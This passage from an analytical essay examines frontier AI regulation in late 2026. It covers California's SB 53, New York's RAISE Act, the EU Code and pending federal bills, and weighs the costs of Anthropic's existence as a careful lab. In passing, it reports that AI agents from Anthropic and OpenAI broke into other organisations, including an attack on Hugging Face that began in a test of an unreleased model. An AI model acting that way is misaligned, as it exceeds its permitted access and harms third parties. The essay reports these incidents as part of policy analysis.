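| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, for models they develop, deploy or operate in New York | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
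| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027 | Independent compliance audits |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign; the AI Act binds the others that sell such models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic can claim some credit for these texts, since its framework came first. But the two state legislatures cited the practices of the major developers as a group, and SB 53 also followed the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had convened.

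Regulation also influences labs' practices. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, and Williams and Freund note that the information in them is broadly what SB 53 and the EU Code already expected companies to give regulators. Some of this new practice may therefore have begun as compliance, although Anthropic went further by promising to publish the reports.

### What each company asked for

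The companies split most clearly in 2024, over a stricter California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments so that the state would mostly punish developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. After the legislature adopted some of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, but his company xAI later failed FLI's safety index. A company's position on a law is therefore weak evidence of how careful it is. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

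Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole European Code of Practice, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

By autumn 2026 the leading American companies were all asking for some kind of outside check. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, lists several of the proposals:

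- OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require outside evaluation of the largest developers.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.
- Anthropic's Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and in November he added a legal waiting period before a stronger model may help to build its successors.
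- Musk wanted the American labs and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release.

Amodei's waiting period would be the heaviest burden on the companies, because it delays the work they most want to speed up. The FRONTIER Act would require less change from OpenAI, which already had a framework and was about to invite assessors in. The bill's sponsors introduced it in July, two months before Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators, so the two men may have made those promises partly because they expected a law.

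### Accords and bills in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. The closest thing to a national agreement was the White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

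| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Industry standards body | Test advanced models before release | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | In the House; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
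| American AI Security Act | Require government review before release | Referred to House committees in November |

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill most similar to SB 53. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size, including risk frameworks, audits and incident reports. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

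The bill's sponsors now disagree about how far it should override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also add disclosure and aud requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him.

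The difference matters to anyone relying on law to raise the minimum, because a state that learned of a new danger could add a stricter audit under Trahan's version but not under the original. OpenAI announced its support before she proposed the change, so it is unclear which version the company prefers.

The timing is also uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hopes to pass one of the summer's AI bills before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would write CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In the new Congress, Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects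 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but is unsure how much can pass.

One weakness of the standards body is that its members would probably be the companies it tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants companies that fail a test to have to fix the fault. A body that could publish bad results but not require fixes would work about as well as the voluntary evaluations labs already allow.

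### How much the laws leave to the companies

Karnofsky conceded in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under particular conditions, and American laws since then have not changed that. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to have thresholds and safeguards, but let it choose both. A developer could comply even if it set its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, as long as it published and followed the document containing its thresholds and safeguards.

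The EU Code comes closer to requiring companies to stop, since a signatory may go ahead only if it finds a model's risks acceptable. But the signatory writes the criteria and makes the first judgement, so how much the commitment restrains anyone will depend on whether the European Commission challenges judgements it thinks are wrong.

The American fines are also small. SB 53's framework duty applies only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. In the earlier model of two developers racing to deploy, the leader would wait as long as the planner only if a law charged it 5 for deploying, which is between 41% and 75% of the prizes for which it deploys too early. No state fine is nearly that large. A lawsuit could do a company more damage than the fine, through bad publicity and the documents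 that come out in court.

Some evidence suggests that SB 53 has not made xAI, the weakest American lab, careful. The law almost certainly covers xAI, yet the company failed FLI's index, which used evidence up to June 2026, five months after the law took effect. Its grade might have been worse without the law, and five months is a short time in which to judge its effect. But xAI already had a framework and scored badly, so a duty to publish one was never likely to help much.

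Companies may also promise less if their promises are enforceable. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. If that is the document a court would enforce, the stricter parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary. SB 53 probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, though, because Karnofsky had been pressing for that change since about February 2025, months before Newsom signed the law.

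California's whistleblower clause also doesn't cover warnings to outside evaluators. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who told an outside evaluator about a danger would need some other legal protection, which is relevant after the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals.

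Some pending bills would go much further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown and fine a company $20 million for each day it disobeyed an emergency order. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

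The security bill follows Karnofsky's route by making a voluntary practice compulsory, since labs had already been giving government testers early access for two years. The shutdown bill is more a response to an accident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

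The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a smaller proposal introduced in May, would have regulators set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". If the bill passed, a framework that required almost nothing of a company would no longer satisfy the law.

### Whether voluntary rules hold back stronger ones

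Critics of voluntary frameworks argue that they give politicians a reason to leave the industry alone, or to pass a weak law where a strong one was possible. Events since 2024 lend this argument some support. SB 1047 failed, and the California State Assembly's analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". New York's legislature also weakened its bill, cutting the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

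Anthropic, the most careful of the large labs, supported the objection more directly in 2024 when it asked California to drop some of the enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred. The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to share models for testing but stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

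The sequence does not show that the frameworks caused the weakness. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and most of the big developers had lobbied against it. In both states, the legislators who cited the voluntary frameworks argued that a law was needed because some companies were not doing what others did. Without a working example, a legislature hesitant about SB 1047's approach might have passed nothing.

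The objection is stronger as a claim about how strict the law ends up being. If officials mainly ask what developers already do, a law is unlikely to demand more than the best labs do today. New York then moved its fines and its definition of a large developer towards California's, so one state's modest law helped limit the next. A careful lab can raise that limit by doing more, but only with precautions cheap enough for legislators to impose on everyone.

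A careful lab can also lobby for rules that it would not follow alone. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning called for. They said that if Anthropic cannot adopt the strongest safeguards while its rivals do without them, it should be pressing hard for a law that binds them all. Amodei's proposals in the autumn partly addressed that criticism.

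Karnofsky thought officials might conclude from the February policy that companies' talk of stronger safeguards meant little, since Anthropic no longer planned to adopt all of them by itself. Or they might conclude that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He believes both conclusions are mostly true. The bills of late 2026 suggest that some members of Congress have reached the second conclusion, though the summer's attacks probably did more to persuade them than Anthropic's policy did.

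Voluntary frameworks therefore probably led to a modest law sooner, and there is little sign that they prevented a strong one. Officials should still be wary of a company that offers a voluntary agreement as a reason not to legislate.

### Whether large labs write rules to burden small ones

The opposite complaint is that careful labs want too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit from rules that cost them money if those rules cost smaller competitors relatively more.

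The economic argument is sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. To use invented figures, if audits and paperwork cost any large developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. A standards body run by the leading labs could add to this disadvantage by designing tests around their own methods or taking longer to assess newcomers' models.

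But the state laws are poor evidence for the accusation, because they put the main burdens on the largest companies. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main fines in both laws apply only to large developers. New York replaced its computing-based definition with the revenue test, which spares more small companies. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

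Regulatory capture is a more plausible worry where large companies seek weaker rules for themselves. A federal law that stopped states from adding obligations, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done, would suit every big developer. A standards body whose members could vote down a strict test would suit them too. Officials may best judge a company's sincerity by whether it still supports a bill once the bill lets states add obligations.

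Exempting small companies also weakens the protection against misuse. The weakest-link rule applies to any developer whose model can help someone make a weapon, however little the developer earns. California's legislature accepted that smaller developers' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and said it might then need to pass more legislation. An exemption based on what a model can do would spare most start-ups without exempting those with dangerous models, but someone would have to test each model first.

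### Which developers stay outside

The computing threshold creates a similar gap. The American state laws don't cover a model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, however capable it is, and training methods keep improving. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

Foreign companies can still be subject to these laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that where a developer is headquartered does not decide whether New York's law applies, and Morrison Foerster thinks that California's may reach beyond the state. The EU's Act covers any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU. Mistral is the best example of a company that ignored a voluntary promise but is still within reach of the law. It never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but as a French company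 it cannot easily avoid European law.

American law is harder to enforce against a Chinese developer with no American office. New York could fine Z.ai if the company met the state's thresholds and its model operated there, but collecting the fine would be harder. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord. Musk's plan for mutual testing is the only industry proposal on Rubio-Licht's list that names Chinese labs as participants, and it depends on their agreement.

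Open weights leave another gap. SB 53 treats publishing the weights as a release, so a large developer has to report its risk assessment first, but the law doesn't require the safeguards to keep working on a user's own computer. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, another pending bill that MeriTalk describes, would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices. That may protect government systems, but a criminal could still download the same model at home.

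Both state laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the most dangerous use of a frontier model turned out to be military, neither law would do much to regulate it.

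## What the lab's existence costs

A careful lab has to be a large AI company to influence rivals and legislators, and that has drawbacks. It adds a competitor to the race and uses staff and money that might have done more good elsewhere. People may also trust its promises more than they should, and it may be slow to ask for restrictions that would hurt its own sales.

### One more competitor

A careful lab has to stay near the frontier, where its models can push rivals to hurry and its sales can draw more money into the race. If powerful AI arrives sooner as a result, everybody has less time to learn how to control it.

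Some critics in the AI safety community say that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists" even before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he wanted the company to scale up its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, expecting the lead to give his team time to make them safe. He wanted to use 10,000 advanced chips at once for GPT-3, when other researchers thought a few dozen was a lot, and some colleagues argued for going more gradually. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, apparently sooner than Amodei had wanted, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began pressing for bigger models of their own.

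The episode gives good reason to doubt plans to get ahead first and slow down later, because Amodei's lead was useful only if the rest of the company agreed to wait. But Anthropic's existence didn't cause it, since OpenAI released GPT-3 before Anthropic was founded.

The best evidence that Anthropic sped up a rival concerns ChatGPT. Reuters reported in June 2026 (reprinted by Inside Retail) that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told his staff to release one as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, three to four months before the date OpenAI had considered. Reuters relied on four unnamed people, but *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) had described the sudden two-week deadline within months of the event.

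Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier in 2022 and held it back for safety research. Holding it back did not prevent this acceleration, because a rumour about an unreleased product was enough to cause it.

The effect of an early product launch is less clear. In 2023 a commenter on Karnofsky's playbook estimated that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by hastening ChatGPT and GPT-4, and expected the effect to compound. Karnofsky replied that launching a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. If ChatGPT had launched later, he argued, research would have continued in the meantime, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and officials would have started paying attention later. He had worried about this kind of acceleration much more in mid-2022 than he did after ChatGPT came out,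 when one more competitor made less difference.

Neither of them had data, but Karnofsky's distinction between a product and the underlying research seems right. If so, most of this harm occurred in 2022. It should count in any judgement of Anthropic's history, but an official or job applicant deciding what to do now cannot undo it.

To give a sense of scale with invented figures, suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower each rival's 10% risk by one percentage point. Losing four months then leaves each rival at about 10.3%, and the total risk under the any-failure rule rises from 35.7% to 36.6%. That increase is much smaller than the 5.2-point reduction in risk from having the careful lab instead of a careless one. But compared with having no fifth lab, the careful lab now adds 2.3 points of risk, rather than the 1.3 it would add if rivals lost no time.

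### The promise not to lead

Anthropic once gave people reason to expect that it would not try to lead the AI race. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it had begun releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. At least two early investors reportedly understood Amodei to mean that Anthropic would release only models that others had already matched. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier.

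Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had the same impression and saw no sign that anyone at Anthropic tried to correct it, though he allows that the company may never have strictly promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, concedes that most of the evidence is private. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks talk of not pushing the frontier did more to attract safety-minded recruits than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders cannot determine what Amodei promised, but many people believed something about the company that turned out to be false, and the company benefited while they believed it.

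By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI labs. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Orders of that size encourage suppliers to build more chips and data centres, which other labs can use later. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is to have AI improve its own successors. In that stock market filing, Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

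### Whether rivals would have raced anyway

Anthropic's defenders reply that the other companies would have raced without it. This argument was doubtful in 2022. Hao found that Google and the Chinese companies put very large sums into language models only after ChatGPT showed there was a market. The argument is much more convincing in 2026, when several companies have strong models and plenty of money. When the Pentagon cut Anthropic off over its limits on military use, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

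The timing of releases could help to show how much Anthropic still speeds up its rivals:

| Evidence | If Anthropic speeds rivals up | If they would race anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's planned launch date | Moves forward after news from Anthropic | Stays the same |
| Speed of response to other companies | Slower than the response to Anthropic | About the same |
| What the rival launches | Work that it started or expanded in response | A finished model that it was holding back |
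| Rivals' pace while Anthropic delays training | Slows down | Stays the same or speeds up |

ChatGPT's launch is the only case here in which a rival is known to have moved a date. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that people expect an OpenAI release soon after every Anthropic one, and vice versa. The companies may be pushing each other to build models faster, or they may be holding finished models until a rival's announcement.

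Reuters also describes Anthropic and OpenAI each changing direction because of the other. Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic improved Claude Code in late 2025. These changes show that the companies respond to each other, but shifting resources from one kind of work to another doesn't necessarily speed up AI as a whole. Anthropic's current delay in training its next model may provide better evidence if rivals' schedules become public.

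### What the staff and funders would otherwise have done

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the filing Mowshowitz cites. How much the world loses by their working there depends on what each would have done instead. If an engineer would otherwise have built models at xAI, the world loses nothing when they join Anthropic. If a researcher would have tested models for a nonprofit, advised a government or campaigned for a slowdown, the world loses that work, and their work at Anthropic has to be more useful to make up for it. An engineer who would otherwise have left AI speeds up the race by joining.

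The size of each group is hard to estimate. Thomas's remark about recruiting suggests that the safety-minded group was large enough to matter, since reassurance about the frontier would have attracted only people who cared about it.

If the founders had stayed at OpenAI after 2020, the company would have kept some of its most senior advocates of caution, but also many of the people who built GPT-3. They had already failed to hold back GPT-3's release, so they might not have restrained the company later either. They could instead have campaigned publicly against scaling, which few critics would have known more about.

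Some of Anthropic's first investors were wealthy people in the AI safety community who might otherwise have funded safety research or campaigning. Later investors were much less likely to have funded such work. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested $26 billion alongside the public share sale in November. Without Anthropic, those companies would probably have spent the money on chips, data centres or another AI developer. The early investments were much smaller, but they took more from safety work and did more to determine whether the lab would exist.

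Some of that money may come back through Anthropic's employees, who have pledged shares to charity. The company gives them extra votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to those pledges. The gifts could eventually pay for far more safety research than the first investors could have afforded, but they could also make charities reluctant to criticise the company whose shares fund them.

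An outside evaluator that runs on donations needs a donor's money more than Anthropic does. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a further gift or investment would make almost no difference to it. A safety researcher choosing between jobs would likewise add little to Anthropic's staff of 5,300 but a good deal to a small team, such as the six people METR has inside Anthropic.

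### Whether a careful reputation misleads people

An official who believes that Anthropic will stop at a dangerous threshold may see less need for a law, and a recruit who believes it may worry less about helping to build stronger models. If the company later changes its commitments, they will already have made their choices based on the old ones.

Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, it broke promises that people had relied on and made future agreements with labs and governments harder. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before any model made it necessary, and he doesn't think it should have paused merely to keep its word. But he thinks a company has to answer for breaking a promise even if it was right to break it.

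The strength of the complaint depends on how firm the promise sounded. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not claiming that they would never change.

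Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's text always allowed Anthropic to revise it. He accepts that people could easily get a different impression and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He always saw the original as a first version, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as a "sacred cow". He argues that because AI changes quickly, a rigid promise can hold a company to something that no longer makes anyone safer. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits.

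The revision clause is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic broke the terms of its own policy, but not against the charge that it let people rely on firmer commitments than the policy made. Thomas's evidence on the second charge carries weight because he works for the company. He concedes that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than the new policy does. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself, though he says Karnofsky had been consistent from the beginning.

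Thomas also says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025. The public learned of the change in February 2026, so for about thirteen months outsiders relied on a promise that many insiders knew the company might drop. No company announces every idea it considers, but many outsiders cared about this promise most.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, suggested that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting but disputed the point about governments, saying the aim had been to make such commitments easier to turn into law. The state laws that followed partly support him, although none requires a pause.

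The evidence that Anthropic gave recruits false assurance is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it did so to officials is weak. Both groups should now treat a lab's promise as a statement of what its present leaders intend, which is close to how Anthropic describes its decisions to investors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that, in the filing, Anthropic calls the decision to release a model a matter of judgement and does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

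Mowshowitz promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. Its training delay in November was a step in that direction, but about six weeks is hardly an extended pause.

### Selling AI while asking for restraint

The commenter who debated Karnofsky in 2023 thought running a careful lab was incompatible with most work on slowing AI down. The lab has to attract investors and staff, which is hard if it says too loudly that development should stop until someone can show it is safe. The commenter expected such a lab to accept some regulation but resist any rule that substantially slowed progress, and preferred public campaigns against the labs, modelled on those of the animal welfare movement.

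Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious. A rule that binds every company doesn't necessarily hurt any one of them, and large companies in other industries have supported regulation that slowed them down. He agreed that a hostile campaign could do some good.

Anthropic's finances have since made the commenter's worry more serious. Of its $895 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It could survive a short halt in training, because it had nearly twice that amount in cash and short-term investments and could still sell its existing models. A halt of several years would be much harder to survive. As NDTV Profit explains, Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed.

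Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that models may develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place, yet it presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

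In March 2026, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, accused AI companies of stalling meaningful regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. He argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He called Anthropic perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety.

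The dates count against the strongest version of Tegmark's charge. ChatGPT set off the commercial race in November 2022, ten months before any company published a safety framework that legislators could have copied. The charge is more convincing about the years that followed, when Anthropic asked California to weaken parts of SB 1047. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's leaders spent years avoiding describing the danger fully and urgently. I.M.J. McInnis, replying to Karnofsky, argued that frontier developers help create political will, so a lab that dismisses a pause as unrealistic makes one less likely.

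Anthropic's message changed in the autumn of 2026. In a September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time to work on alignment. OpenAI joined him in calling for a slowdown. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

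So a company that sells AI can ask for a slowdown, and the commenter's prediction was too pessimistic. But the two companies asked only after their own agents had broken into other organisations, and neither proposed a complete halt. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October filing indicated that the company would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it did better than that, deciding on its own to delay a training run.

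Public shareholders cannot easily make Amodei break his promise. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. These arrangements don't protect the promise from the founders, who, on Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Officials can expect Anthropic to support rules that it could survive, but they will probably have to hear the case for a halt lasting years from people with no commercial interest in AI.

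### How the costs change with the comparison world

All of the acceleration counts against Anthropic if no other lab would have taken its place. If a careless replacement was likely, little of it does, because that lab would also have hurried OpenAI, perhaps more than Anthropic did.

If a careless lab would otherwise have taken the careful lab's place, it would have used most of the same engineers and money, so the careful lab's existence doesn't take them away from other uses. But many of the safety researchers would have refused to work for a careless lab, so the work they would have done outside the industry is lost whether or not a careless lab would have taken its place.

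Anthropic's advocacy looks good compared with that of a careless company that would have fought every serious rule, but less good compared with a world without a fifth lab, where some of Anthropic's staff might have been independent critics with no shares to protect.

The harm from false assurance is about the same whether Anthropic is compared with a lab that has no reputation for care or with no lab at all, because neither would have reassured anyone. Defenders can answer most of the charge that Anthropic sped up AI development by showing that a careless company would have taken its place. That doesn't answer the recruits who joined because of a promise the company later withdrew.
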